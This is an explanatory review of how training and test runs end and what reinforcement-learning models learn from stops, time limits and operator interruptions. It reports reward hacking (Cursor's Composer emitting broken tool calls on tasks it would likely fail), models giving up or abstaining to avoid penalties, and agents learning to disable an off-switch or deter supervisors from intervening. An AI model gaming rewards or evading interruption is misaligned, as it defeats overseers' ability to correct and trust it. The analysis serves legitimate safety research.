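# What AI models learn from how and when their training and test runs end

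## How do training and test runs end, and what reaches the model?

Developers train and test AI models by having them attempt tasks repeatedly. An attempt ends when the model finishes, a limit on time or length cuts it off, or a person stops it. Much of this training is reinforcement learning, in which a program scores each attempt and adjusts the model so that behaviour with good scores becomes more common. How an attempt ends can change its score, or determine whether it gets one at all, which can change what the model learns. People who train simulated robots and game players have long had to deal with this. Language models raise a newer issue, because they sometimes write distress expressions when a task goes badly, and the people running the task may react to them. A distress expression is text that reads as protest, despair or suffering, whether or not any feeling lies behind it.

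Suppose a tester is red-teaming a model, which means trying to provoke bad behaviour from it. The tester sets a programming task that has no solution and answers every attempt with abuse. After thirty turns, the model writes that it cannot go on and asks to stop, and the tester closes the session. Nobody can tell from the transcript alone whether the model has learned that protesting ends hard tasks. That depends on what happened to the session afterwards and why the tester closed it.

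### Episodes, rewards and resets

An episode is one attempt at a task, from its start to whatever ends it. For a language model, the recorded attempt is also called a rollout. The model acts on an environment, which may be a simulated racetrack, a computer terminal or a conversation. Gymnasium, a widely used open-source library for building such environments, has two main commands (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, *Gymnasium*, 2024). "Reset" puts the environment in a starting state and begins an episode. "Step" carries out one action and returns a new observation and a reward, which is a number scoring what just happened.

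The policy is the model's way of choosing actions. The return is the discounted sum of rewards from some point to the end of the episode: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count less. The goal of training is to find a policy with a high expected return.

These terms apply to language models with little change. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats the language model as the policy and the next token, a word or piece of a word, as an action. The episode runs from the first token of the response until the model produces a special end-of-sequence token or reaches a maximum length. Rewards are typically zero at every step but the last, when a program or another model grades the result, and nearly all training setups use γ = 1. In these setups, every token in the response has the same return,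 the final grade, however long the response is. The stopping point therefore matters a lot, because it determines what text the grader sees.

A reset returns the environment to its start but does not change the model's weights. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they are all that a model carries from one episode to the next unless someone also gives it notes. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* describes an automated red-teaming tool, Petri, that uses an auditor model, a target model and a judge model. The auditor invents a scenario, plays the user and fabricates tool results. The target responds, and the judge scores the transcript afterwards. The auditor can also roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try a different approach. After a rollback, the auditor remembers all of the discarded branch, but the target remembers none of it. If the target had protested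 in that branch and the auditor had backed off, only the auditor could learn from that exchange.

### Who or what ends a run

The model often ends the run itself by producing an end-of-sequence token. This token is an action like any other, so training can make it more or less likely at a given point. Agents, which work through many rounds of tool use, usually need a clearer signal. UK AISI's *ReAct Agent* describes the standard agent in Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software. In this setup, the model calls a "submit" tool when it has an answer. If it stops calling tools without submitting, it gets an automatic message urging it to continue or submit, because models often stop by accident. If the developer turns off the submit tool, the run ends when the model stops calling tools.

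A model can also give up while appearing to finish. In its system card (the technical report that accompanies a release) for the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes "answer thrashing", in which the model tries to write one word, writes another, notices, and fails again, expressing anger and distress. Anthropic estimates that this happened in about 0.01% of training transcripts. The model usually recovered, but occasionally it gave up and submitted a null answer, such as an empty list, which the software treats as an ordinary completed episode.

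Many other runs end when they reach a set limit. According to UK AISI's *Setting Limits*, a developer using Inspect can cap clock time, working time, messages, turns, tokens or cost. A run that hits a cap still gets a score, nearly always "incorrect". By default, an Inspect agent's run also ends when it fills the model's context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. Some of these limits depend on how much the model writes, but none depend on the content, so complaints count toward a token limit just as code does.

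A run can also be stopped from outside. UK AISI's *Agent Intervention* describes how an operator watching an Inspect run can cancel it with a keystroke and choose whether to score it as it stands or treat it as an error. The log marks the stop as a limit of type "operator". *Babysitting Evals (ACP Control Channel)*, a guide from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, explains how an AI agent can watch and cancel runs on a person's behalf. If a run crashes, Inspect can leave it without a score or, with an option set out in UK AISI's *Handling Errors*, score it from whatever state it had reached.

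The operator's choice between a score and an error matters more in training than in a test, where it is mostly bookkeeping. In training, it would decide whether the same stop went into the data as a failed attempt or was left out, and those have very different effects on the model.

### Termination and truncation

Reinforcement learning researchers also classify endings by whether any further reward was possible. Termination is an ending that belongs to the task, such as success, failure or a robot falling over, after which no more reward is possible. Truncation is an ending imposed by a limit when the task could have continued. Towers and colleagues describe it as running out of time and deciding to stop there.

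Their example is a racing game in which a car has to complete a set number of laps as fast as possible. If crossing the finish line terminates the episode, nothing after the line counts, so the car loses nothing by crossing at a speed that would put it into the wall a second later. In a second version, the track and cars are the same, but the software labels the finish as a truncation. The learning algorithm then estimates the reward the car would have received had the race continued, a step called bootstrapping. Because that estimate is low for a car about to hit a wall, the policy learns to drive as though the race continues. It gives up some speed within the laps that count and crosses the line in a better position to keep driving.

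Reaching a time limit can count as either termination or truncation. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, part of Gymnasium's official documentation, treats it as termination if the limit is part of the task and the agent can observe the time remaining, as in a timed exam. If the limit is imposed from outside the task and the agent cannot observe it, the ending is a truncation. The older version of the library reported both with a single "done" signal, so much training code treated truncated episodes as if no further reward could have followed.

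The Farama Foundation counts any externally defined stopping condition as truncation, which would include a tester closing the session. It is better to use a separate word, interruption, for a stop that a person or monitoring system imposes during an episode, because a tester, unlike a time limit, can react to a plea from the model.

### Four routes from an ending to a model

A test that changes no weights and leaves no record teaches the model nothing, because the session never appears in its later input. This is true however upsetting the exchange is to read and however the tester responded. Such tests are routine. Anthropic has included Petri audits in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. But leaving no record is harder than it sounds, because test software is built to keep records. Inspect, for example, writes every operator message and interruption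 into the transcript.

An ending can affect the model in four ways. The most direct is a weight update from the episode itself, which can happen outside a laboratory. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer partly on real sessions with users. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle that collects users' responses, turns them into rewards, updates the weights and can deploy a new version about every five hours. If the session in the opening example fed a system like this one, the way it ended could affect the reward and, within a day, the model.

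Developers also choose which episodes to train on, and that choice affects what a model learns even though nobody meant it as a reward. The best real example is Cursor's model Composer, which calls tools as it works, for instance to read a file. Cursor at first discarded every training example with an invalid tool call. On a task Composer was likely to fail, an honest attempt risked a negative reward, while a broken call got the attempt discarded without a penalty. Composer came to emit broken calls on just those tasks, and Cursor fixed the problem by keeping those examples and counting them as negative. A model could learn to express distress in the same way if developers routinely discarded distressed transcripts. This is the most plausible form of the worry about protest, but it is still an analogy. No known experiment trains a language model with stops that depend on its protests, and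 a malformed tool call is simpler to learn than a well-timed complaint.

Records of a test can also enter later training data, usually that of a successor to the model that took the test. The most familiar example is contamination, where the answers to public tests turn up in training text. Anthropic filters its training data for such material and still found some signs of memorisation in all three versions of SWE-bench, a set of software repair problems. On one problem, Claude Mythos Preview worked out its own solution and then reproduced the exact helper functions of the reference solution. Anthropic concluded that memorisation was not the main reason for the model's improved scores, but the finding shows that test material can get through a filter built to catch it. Few filters are designed to catch another kind of test material, published transcripts in which a tester gives in to a model's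 protests.

An ending can also affect a model through its memory or context, without changing the weights. Some long-running agents periodically summarise what has happened, clear the working context, and continue from the original prompt plus the summary. Yang and colleagues include this technique in their survey. If a summary noted that the user dropped the task after an objection, the model would see that note during the next task. Similarly, when an operator interrupts an agent within a single Inspect session and then lets it continue, the agent's next input contains a cancelled tool call and whatever the operator typed. A model can adapt to that text immediately, and the adaptation lasts as long as the text stays in its context.

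### Coincidence, common cause and contingency

Even when there is a way for a run's ending to reach the model, what the model can learn from it depends on why the run stopped. The tester who closed the session just after the model protested may have done so because the hour was up. In that case the timing was a coincidence, and the tester would have closed the session after a cheerful message too.

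A hopeless task can also cause both the protest and the stop. This is probably common, because repeated failure does bring out expressions of distress. Anthropic reports a run in which Claude Mythos Preview needed a command-line tool to answer a simple question, but the tool returned no output. The model made 847 attempts, with increasingly strange workarounds, and left comments in its code such as "This is getting desperate". Almost any token limit or cost-conscious operator would end a run like that, whether or not the model complained. Across many such transcripts, desperate language would still tend to appear shortly before the end.

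The remaining possibility is that the tester stopped because of the protest. The ending then actually depends on what the model did, and this contingency can arise from kindness or from test design. The forum post *What would an IRB-like policy for AI experiments look like* draws on the institutional review boards that vet research on human subjects. It proposes monitors that watch experiments for signs that a model is distressed or wants to leave, and that alert people who can then pause or change the experiment. The proposal expressly excludes training, but it would deliberately make stopping an experiment depend on protest. Petri can create the same contingency without any concern for welfare. According to the tool's documentation from Safety Research, the auditor ends an audit "when objectives are met", and if the objective was to make the target lose its composure, an expression of distress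 meets it.

What a model expresses during a run can also affect training less directly, through changes to tasks rather than to single runs. Anthropic sometimes used signs of negative affect to find and fix badly framed training tasks. Expressions of distress then affected later training, although the fixes did not necessarily reward any episode that contained them.

The transcript may read identically in all of these cases, but they differ in whether the model learns something true. With a coincidence or a common cause, a model that came to protest in order to end tasks would have learned a spurious lesson, because the protests did not cause the endings. With a contingency, the lesson would be true, because protest did end hard tasks during training, even though the designers never intended it to. More data helps with coincidences, which average out over many episodes. It does not help with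 a common cause unless someone compares attempts at equally hard tasks with and without the protest. Neither remedy works for a contingency, since more episodes and cleaner comparisons would only help the model learn it faster.

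## When does an ending change what a model learns?

When a tester ends a session because the model protested, training can make protest more or less likely. Protest becomes more likely if the stopped attempt scores higher than continuing would have, and less likely if it scores lower. The result therefore depends on both the tester's decision to stop and the score the developer chooses for stopped attempts.

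### From a score to an update

Most reinforcement learning on language models uses a policy gradient. The model samples actions from its policy, and training adjusts the weights to make each action more or less likely, in proportion to the return that followed. In the notation of Yang and colleagues, the update is the average of ∇ ln π(a|s) × Q(s,a). Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in situation s, ∇ ln π(a|s) is the direction to move the weights to make action a more likely, and Q(s,a) is the expected return after taking that action.

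Raw returns make these updates noisy, so trainers subtract a baseline from each return and use the difference, called the advantage. Subtracting the baseline does not change the average update as long as the baseline does not depend on the action. Making one action more likely makes the others less likely, so a constant added to every return cancels out on average.

For language models, the baseline is usually the mean reward of a group of attempts at the same task. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus that mean, and every token in the attempt gets the same advantage. Training therefore encourages or discourages a protest halfway through a long attempt based on the reward for the whole attempt.

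GRPO, the best-known method of this kind, also divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue against this in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* because it gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Their version uses only the reward minus the mean. Dividing by a positive number never changes the sign of an advantage, so the examples below leave out the division.

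An attempt's own reward is part of the group mean, so the baseline does depend slightly on the action. This is harmless. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) and *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) both show that subtracting the group mean is the same as comparing each attempt with the average of the others, apart from a constant factor. In a group of eight, that factor shrinks every update by one eighth.

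### What an ending is worth

Some methods also learn a value function V(s), an estimate of the return still to come from situation s. After each action, training moves the estimate for the previous situation toward a target. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) sets out what the target should be for a task with no natural time limit. If the environment ended the episode, which is called a termination, the target is r, the reward just received. Otherwise, including when a time limit cut the episode off, the target is r + γV(s'), where s' is the situation the agent reached. Treating an ending as a termination therefore means counting everything after it as worth zero.

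Ending is attractive when the value assigned to the end exceeds the expected value of going on, so an ending worth 0 is a good result for an agent that expects to lose points. Suppose a right answer earns +1, a wrong one −1, and the model has a chance p of being right. Going on is then worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that an ending worth 0 beats this whenever p is below one half. If a wrong answer earns 0 instead of −1, going on is worth p, which is never less than 0, so the same ending is never better.

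*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two tiny tasks that test whether a learning algorithm handles endings properly. Each has three states and lasts at most ten moves. From the first state, the agent can only move to the second. From the second, it can go back to the first or move to the third, which ends the episode. In EarlyTerm+ every move earns +1, so the best policy is to move back and forth between the first two states until time runs out. In EarlyTerm− every move earns −1, so the best policy is to end the episode as soon as possible. When the agent first reaches the second state, nine moves remain, so it loses only one more point if it leaves immediately, compared with nine if it stays until time runs out.

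The researchers used these tasks to test algorithms that are not given the true rewards. These algorithms use an expert's demonstrations to learn a reward function, which scores how expert-like each move is. Three implementations of one such algorithm, GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), were trained on demonstrations of the right behaviour in each task. Two of them matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random on EarlyTerm−, because their learned rewards were biased upward, which led them to prolong every episode. The third did the reverse, because its learned rewards were biased downward, which led it to cut every episode short.

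*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) had already traced this problem to the formulas that convert a score for resembling the expert into a reward. One common formula never gives a negative reward and another never gives a positive one, while the end of the episode implicitly counts as zero. In the paper's example of the first formula, an expert walks straight to a goal, but that route earns about 0.77 and a route with a pointless loop earns about 1.06.

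A third formula can give positive or negative rewards, but it tends to give negative ones early in training, when a novice is easy to tell from an expert. Agents trained with it often learn to finish early instead of learning the task. A language model facing a problem far beyond its ability is in a similar position, since nearly everything it tries scores below zero.

As a remedy, Kostrikov and colleagues propose learning a value for the ended state instead of assuming it is zero. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) points out a weakness in this approach. A task can end in several ways, and only some of them count as completing it. If solving a problem and being excused from it lead to the same "ended" state, being excused gets some of the credit for solving it.

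Language-model training rarely has a learned value estimate to fill in for the rest of a stopped attempt. Yang and colleagues find that nearly all current methods use the complete return of each attempt. Someone therefore has to choose a score for stopped attempts, or the software will apply its default.

### Why coincidences wash out and contingencies do not

Suppose a model at some point in a task protests with probability q and keeps working with probability 1 − q. Training adjusts the log-odds of protesting. An attempt with advantage A raises the log-odds by (1 − q)A if the model protested and lowers them by qA if it did not. If the ending has nothing to do with the protest, A is the same on average in both cases. The average change is then q(1 − q)A − (1 − q)qA, which is zero for any A.

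The same argument applies to common causes, such as a hopeless task. Because a model samples its actions, it sometimes protests and sometimes doesn't at the same point in the same task, as in a randomised trial. Attempts with and without the protest continue from the same hopeless position, so the task's difficulty doesn't reinforce protest.

A real contingency does not cancel. Let s be the amount by which protesting raises the chance of a stop, and let V_stop and V_go be the values of being stopped and of going on. If a protest that the tester ignores costs nothing, the average push toward protest is

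q(1 − q) × s × (V_stop − V_go).

If s is zero, protesting doesn't affect whether the run stops, so the stop doesn't reinforce or discourage protest. If the model expects the same reward whether the run stops or continues (V_stop equals V_go), testers could stop every time it protests without reinforcing the protest. If V_stop is lower than V_go, training suppresses protest, which may be a problem for anyone who hoped to learn from it.

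Because of the factor q(1 − q), a model that almost never protests will be slow to discover that protesting works. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty graders, describes the same limit on other kinds of exploitation, where a model too weak to produce the behaviour that triggers a grader's error cannot learn to exploit that error.

### Eight attempts at one task

Suppose a model attempts a hard problem eight times. It solves the problem once and gives a wrong answer five times. In the other two attempts it protests, and a tester stops the run. A correct answer scores +1 and a wrong answer scores −1, except in the last row of the table, where a wrong answer scores 0. The columns on the right give each attempt's advantage.

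| Treatment of the two stops | Group mean | Solved | Wrong | Protest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 0 | −0.50 | +1.50 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| Dropped from the group | −0.67 | +1.67 | −0.33 | 0 |
| Score of −0.96, for a 2% chance of success | −0.74 | +1.74 | −0.26 | −0.22 |
| Score of 0, with wrong answers also 0 | 0.125 | +0.875 | −0.125 | −0.125 |

With stops scored 0, training makes protest more likely, even though the protests solved nothing. The six attempts that ran to the end averaged −0.67, so 0 was the better score. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in models trained with +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know". The share of abstentions kept rising in groups that contained only wrong answers and abstentions, and fell in groups with at least one right answer. By the arithmetic, though, an abstention gains whenever wrong answers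 outnumber right ones, which is why the two protests gain here although one attempt succeeded.

The incentive to stop is even stronger when no attempt solves the task. If six wrong answers score −1 and two stops score 0, the mean is −0.75. Each stop is then 0.75 above the mean, so training encourages only the stops.

Dropping the runs that stopped in protest has the same effect as scoring each one at −0.67, the average of the remaining runs, because adding two numbers equal to an average leaves the average unchanged. In this group, that score assumes a one in six chance of success, which is too high for an attempt that was about to fail. The protests themselves get no update, but wrong answers get −0.33, so protest becomes more common relative to wrong answers. Crediting dropped runs with the average of the others also made broken tool calls advantageous for Cursor's Composer on tasks it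 was likely to fail.

The credit a protest gets relative to a wrong answer also grows as more failing attempts end in protest. Suppose that four of the five wrong answers had become protests too, leaving one solved attempt, one wrong answer and six protests. The average of the solved attempt and the wrong answer would be 0, so the wrong answer would get −1 and a protest would get 0. The gap between them would triple, from 0.33 to 1, although the task was no easier and the model was no better at it.

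The third row of the table treats the stop as a truncation and estimates the reward the attempt would probably have received. A 2% chance of success gives an expected reward of 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96. Protests and wrong answers then get nearly the same negative advantage, and the remaining difference of 0.04 comes from the 2% chance. The method depends on the estimate, though. In this group, protest has zero advantage when the estimated chance of success is one in six, so an estimate of 20% would again encourage protest slightly.

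When success earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, protest earns the same as failure, and training favors successful attempts over both. *KARL* (2026) reports that models trained on factual questions with this scoring stopped abstaining altogether, because a guess could only help. Many language-model tasks use similar scoring, so protest is less of a worry for them. The worry could return if long attempts were penalized, since continuing could then be worth less than zero.

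The score given to a stop also affects the other attempts, because it changes the mean they are all compared with. Raising the stop's score from −0.96 to 0 lowers the solved attempt's advantage from 1.74 to 1.50. Pan and colleagues saw signs of this when they raised the reward for abstaining on hard questions. Average accuracy fell from 67.07% to 66.31%, though the difference is small and comes from a single training run. Which attempts are in a group can also determine whether the model updates. A group with identical rewards produces no update, but *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) shows that adding zero-score attempts to an all-correct group gives every correct attempt a positive advantage.

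The example covers a single task, but a model uses the same weights for every task, so what it learns from hard tasks can spread to easy ones. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on trivia questions with +1 for a right answer, a penalty for a wrong one and 0 for a refusal, which ended the response at once. They mixed easy questions, which the model usually got right, with hard ones, which it usually got wrong, so that answering everything lost points on average. The best policy was to refuse only the hard questions.

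Within ten updates, the smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter model had stopped answering easy questions as well as hard ones. On 500 easy questions held out of training, its median probability of answering fell from about 1 to below 0.01, although it was still right 94% to 97% of the time when the researchers forced it to answer. When they removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model stopped answering just as fast and recovered only after more than 6,000 updates.

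The result from Che and colleagues is the closest available evidence that rewarding a language model for exiting hard tasks early can teach it to exit every task early. But they designed the mixture of questions to produce this collapse, and the refusal was a single token at the start of the response. A protest in the model's own words, many turns into a task, might spread less easily to other tasks.

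### When coincidences do leave a mark

The argument that coincidences wash out is about averages over many fresh attempts by the current model, and it can fail in several ways.

An ending may change what a model learns simply because there are too few attempts for chance effects to average out. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) analyse training in which a coin flip decides each reward, and prove that the expected advantage is zero. But by their formula, the average size of an advantage in a group of eight is about 0.93 standard deviations, so single updates are far from zero. If a model protests only a few times in a training run, chance could leave it somewhat more or less inclined to protest, and nothing later would correct this.

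In practice, training also departs from the pure policy gradient because trainers clip each update so that no token's probability changes by more than a set proportion. Chen and colleagues show that under random rewards, clipping makes a model's output less varied and concentrates it on what the model already tended to write. If that carries over to endings, random stops could strengthen an existing habit of protest without rewarding it.

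*Checking the Checkers* reports that random rewards raised one Qwen model's accuracy on the mathematics test MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Researchers disagree about the reason. The model may have memorised part of the test, since it could complete 54.6% of the problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Chen and colleagues doubt that memorisation fully explains the gains, because they found gains in other model families too.

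Imitation is a bigger exception. Developers often collect transcripts, keep the good ones and train the model to reproduce them. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that if the model reproduces them exactly, its policy changes only as far as its actions influence which transcripts pass the filter. Each action's probability is multiplied by the chance of passing after that action, divided by the average chance. A protest that doesn't affect selection therefore stays equally common. But if the filter keeps everything not marked wrong, it keeps three of the eight attempts in the example, and two of those are protests. A model that imitated them exactly would go from protesting in 25% of attempts to 67%.

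Selecting runs by outcome also keeps those that succeeded by luck. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) describes a game in which one action always earns 1 and two others are gambles. A third of the runs that earned 1 came from gambles, so a model trained to imitate those runs will keep gambling no matter how much data it gets.

Imitators can also mistake an effect for a cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example, in which a model learns to drive by copying a human. The images it learns from include a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The model learns to brake when the light is on, which predicts the human's behaviour very well in the recordings. It fails on the road because the light comes on only after the model has braked. A model that never saw the dashboard attends to pedestrians instead and drives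 well.

To test for this, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the imitator's input in several simple control tasks and Atari games. The imitators then needed far more demonstrations to do well, or never did. In Pong, the extra information improved the imitator's predictions on held-out demonstrations but lowered its score in play. The paper also cites other researchers' driving experiment, in which a model given the car's past path made better predictions than one without it but had about twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38).

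Transcripts of stopped tasks could mislead a model in the same way. If failed attempts in a dataset contain complaints shortly before the work stops, a model that imitates them may learn to stop once its own transcript contains a complaint. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) notes that researchers also call this the latching problem, because the model latches on to its own past behaviour.

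More data does not always help. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) argues that much of what de Haan and colleagues attribute to causal confusion is really a mismatch between the situations in the recordings and those the imitator's own actions lead to. But it agrees that an imitator can do badly even with unlimited data when a hidden factor drove the expert's behaviour. A tester's reason for stopping is often hidden in this way, since transcripts seldom record that time ran out.

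Reusing old data also breaks the cancellation, because the attempts no longer come from the current model. Suppose protests occur in 25% of stored attempts but the model now protests 5% of the time. If A is how far the stored attempts scored above the current baseline, the average update to the log-odds of protesting is 0.25 × 0.95A − 0.75 × 0.05A = 0.20A. When A is positive, training makes protest more common again, even though protest never affected the score. Trainers can correct for this by weighting each old action by the ratio of its current probability to its old one.

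Endings stored earlier in training can also mislead an agent. Pardo and colleagues point out that an agent that stays in one place often runs out of time there, while one that moves on never does. If the software stores those time-outs as terminations, the records reflect the habits of an earlier version of the agent. They found that handling time-outs correctly often removed much of the harm that other work had blamed on large stores of old experience.

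This arithmetic does not cover what a model infers from text in its context, such as a note about how an earlier task ended. The note is a single observation. Without a baseline or a matching attempt in which the model did not object, the model may mistake a coincidence for a rule.

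## What do agents in simulated worlds learn from being stopped?

Researchers can test this arithmetic directly with simulated robots and game players by training the same agent under different stopping rules. Some of these agents learned to avoid stops, some ignored them, and one learned to get itself killed. The outcome depended mostly on the value the training software assigned to stopping. None of these agents uses language, so they could influence the length of a run only through their movements.

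### Time limits the agent cannot see

The simplest stop is a time limit. Pardo and colleagues built a small game, Last Moment, to show what goes wrong when an agent can't tell how much time is left. The agent starts in state A. At each step it can stay there, which earns nothing, or jump to state B, which earns 1 point. Once it jumps, it cannot leave B and loses 1 point at every later step. The game ends after a fixed number of steps, so the best plan is to wait until the last step and then jump. An agent that can't tell how much time is left cannot follow this plan, because every step in A looks the same to it, and the best it can do is never jump. If the remaining time is added to its input, the agent can learn the plan.

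This problem is called state aliasing. Two situations look identical to an agent without a clock but are worth different amounts, so the agent estimates an average of their values. In a pole-balancing task, the agent with a clock learned that its expected return shrinks as time runs out, while the agent without one learned a single constant value.

A second game shows how much also depends on the way the software labels the time limit. It takes place on a small grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. Each move costs 1, standing still is free, and an episode lasts at most three steps. Pardo and colleagues trained three agents on it:

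- The agent without a clock always headed for the nearest goal, even when it had too little time to get there.
- The agent with a clock went to the nearest goal if it could reach it in time and otherwise stood still.
- The last agent had no clock, but the software treated the time limit as a truncation and filled in the value of the unseen steps. It always headed for the goal worth 50, however far away.

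The second agent's policy is right if nothing follows the three steps, and the third's is right if the limit exists only to keep training episodes short.

The same split appeared in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. With a clock and a limit of 300 steps, the agent learned to hop efficiently and then throw itself forward just before time ran out, which Pardo and colleagues call a "photo finish". It would have fallen if the simulation had continued. When the software bootstrapped at the time limit, an agent trained on 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours. An agent with neither a clock nor discounting learned to stand still and collect the small bonus for staying upright.

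Time limits can also matter more as an agent improves. In several tasks, agents without a clock did as well as the others early in training, when they usually fell before the limit, but then levelled off. As they got better, they reached the limit more often and so received inconsistent returns for situations that looked alike.

### Interruptions that some agents ignore

Unlike a time limit, which arrives on schedule whatever the agent does, a supervisor usually steps in for a reason. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or fetch a box from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it back in, so the trip earns nothing. A trip outside is then worth 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though the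 person only meant to keep it dry.

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, after many interruptions, it comes to act as though nobody will interrupt it again. Such an agent neither avoids interruptions nor seeks them. In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues describe the aim as having agents learn how the environment works without learning the pattern of interruptions.

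Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's policy. In their example, when a warehouse robot is brought inside because of rain, the rewards for its tasks stay the same, but for a while it behaves as if it had chosen to go in. Whether the interruption affects what the robot learns depends on its learning rule.

Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate Q(s,a) of the return from taking action a in situation s. After each action it moves the estimate toward

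r + γ max Q(s',a'),

which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action available next. Another standard method, Sarsa, uses r + γQ(s',a'), where a' is the action the agent actually takes next. If a supervisor forces a poor action, Sarsa includes that action in its estimate, so places where supervisors step in come to look worse. Q-learning uses the best available action even if the supervisor prevented it.

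Orseau and Armstrong illustrate the difference between Sarsa and Q-learning with an example that has two states and a discount factor of one half. In the first state, the agent can earn 0.9 and stay, or earn 1 and move to the second state. In the second state it can again earn 1, but at least half the time a supervisor forces it to take an action that earns nothing. Without interruptions, earning 1 forever is worth 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or 2. With interruptions, moving to the second state is worth at most 1.75, while staying in the first state is worth 1.8. Sarsa therefore learns to stay where nobody interrupts it, and Q-learning learns to keep earning 1. Sarsa's policy collects more reward as long as the interruptions continue, so it is hard to call that policy a mistake from the agent's side.

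The proof for Q-learning assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The probability of an interruption may approach 1 only gradually, because an agent that is always overridden in some state never explores it. The guarantee applies only in the long run, and interruptions can bias the agent before then.

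The theorem also assumes that the agent continues from wherever the interruption leaves it, so an interruption in this sense is quite different from closing a session. If the software records the stop as the end of the episode, the target for the last action is just r, and Q-learning learns that stopping loses all later reward.

El Mhamdi and colleagues show that the guarantee can also fail when several agents learn at once. They imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare brake when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car gets a small penalty for following too closely but gains more by keeping up its speed, so it learns to tailgate. This deters Adam from braking even though he still has full control of his brakes. This is a thought experiment, but it is the closest case in this literature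 to an agent that learns to influence the person who decides whether to intervene. Using a learning rule like Q-learning in each car separately would not prevent the tailgating, because Adam's interruptions are part of the traffic that Bob's car learns from.

### The off-switch test

In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues tested this theory with neural networks. Their agent has to cross a small warehouse to a goal worth 50 points, losing a point at every step. The route runs through a narrow corridor containing an interruption tile. Each time the agent enters the tile, there is a 50% chance that the software holds it there, still losing points, until the episode ends at 100 steps. A button elsewhere in the warehouse turns off the interruptions, but reaching it takes a few extra steps. An agent that maximises its reward should press the button, because the detour loses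 fewer points on average than risking an interruption. A safely interruptible agent should take the direct route and accept the risk.

The researchers trained two agents for a million steps each, from 20 random starting points, and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. A2C, a policy-gradient method that learns from its own current behaviour, learned to press the button. As the theory predicts, Rainbow, an elaborate form of Q-learning, did not learn to press it.

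Rainbow's indifference to interruption depended on which action its records listed. When the agent tried to move left from the interruption tile, the software made it move up into a wall instead. Leike and colleagues had to change their code so that Rainbow learned from the "up" it carried out. If the records had listed the proposed "left", moving left would have appeared to fail half the time, and the interruption would have looked like a property of the corridor. Later theoretical work by Langlois and Everitt is consistent with this. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) reports their finding that some agents ignore changes to their actions while others learn to avoid changes that reduce their reward.

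A learning rule that doesn't account for a supervisor's interruptions can also fail to account for the agent's own future mistakes. In another of the gridworlds, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, but it then moves at random most of the time and struggles to reach the gold. Rainbow drank the whisky because Q-learning values each action as if the agent will take the best actions afterwards. When Leike and colleagues gave Rainbow the Sarsa rule instead, it learned to avoid the whisky.

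An override can change an agent's behaviour even when the agent learns nothing. Conrad and colleagues simulated a drone whose policy has a memory to track other aircraft it cannot currently see. During an override, someone else steers while the drone's memory continues to fill with observations from the resulting flight. After the drone regained control, its memory held less usable information about the task and it was more likely to collide. The best of three redesigned memories, which accounted for the interruption, cut these collisions by 74%. A cancelled tool call can affect a language model's context in a similar way, though the drone's memory is a set of numbers, with no record in words of who intervened or why.

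### The lander that stayed in the air

The most detailed evidence comes from *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026), which studies emergency stops, where a supervisor ends the run when something looks wrong and gives no other feedback. The agent never sees the task's true reward. It receives −1 when stopped and 0 otherwise, so it can directly learn only to avoid stops.

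One experiment uses Lunar Lander, a simple game in which a spacecraft has to touch down gently on a landing pad. The supervisor stops the run if the craft descends too fast near the ground. An agent can avoid being stopped either by landing well or by staying away from the ground. An agent trained with RLIF, an existing method that trains agents only to avoid stops, learned to stay away from the ground. This gave the supervisor no reason to stop the run, but the craft never landed.

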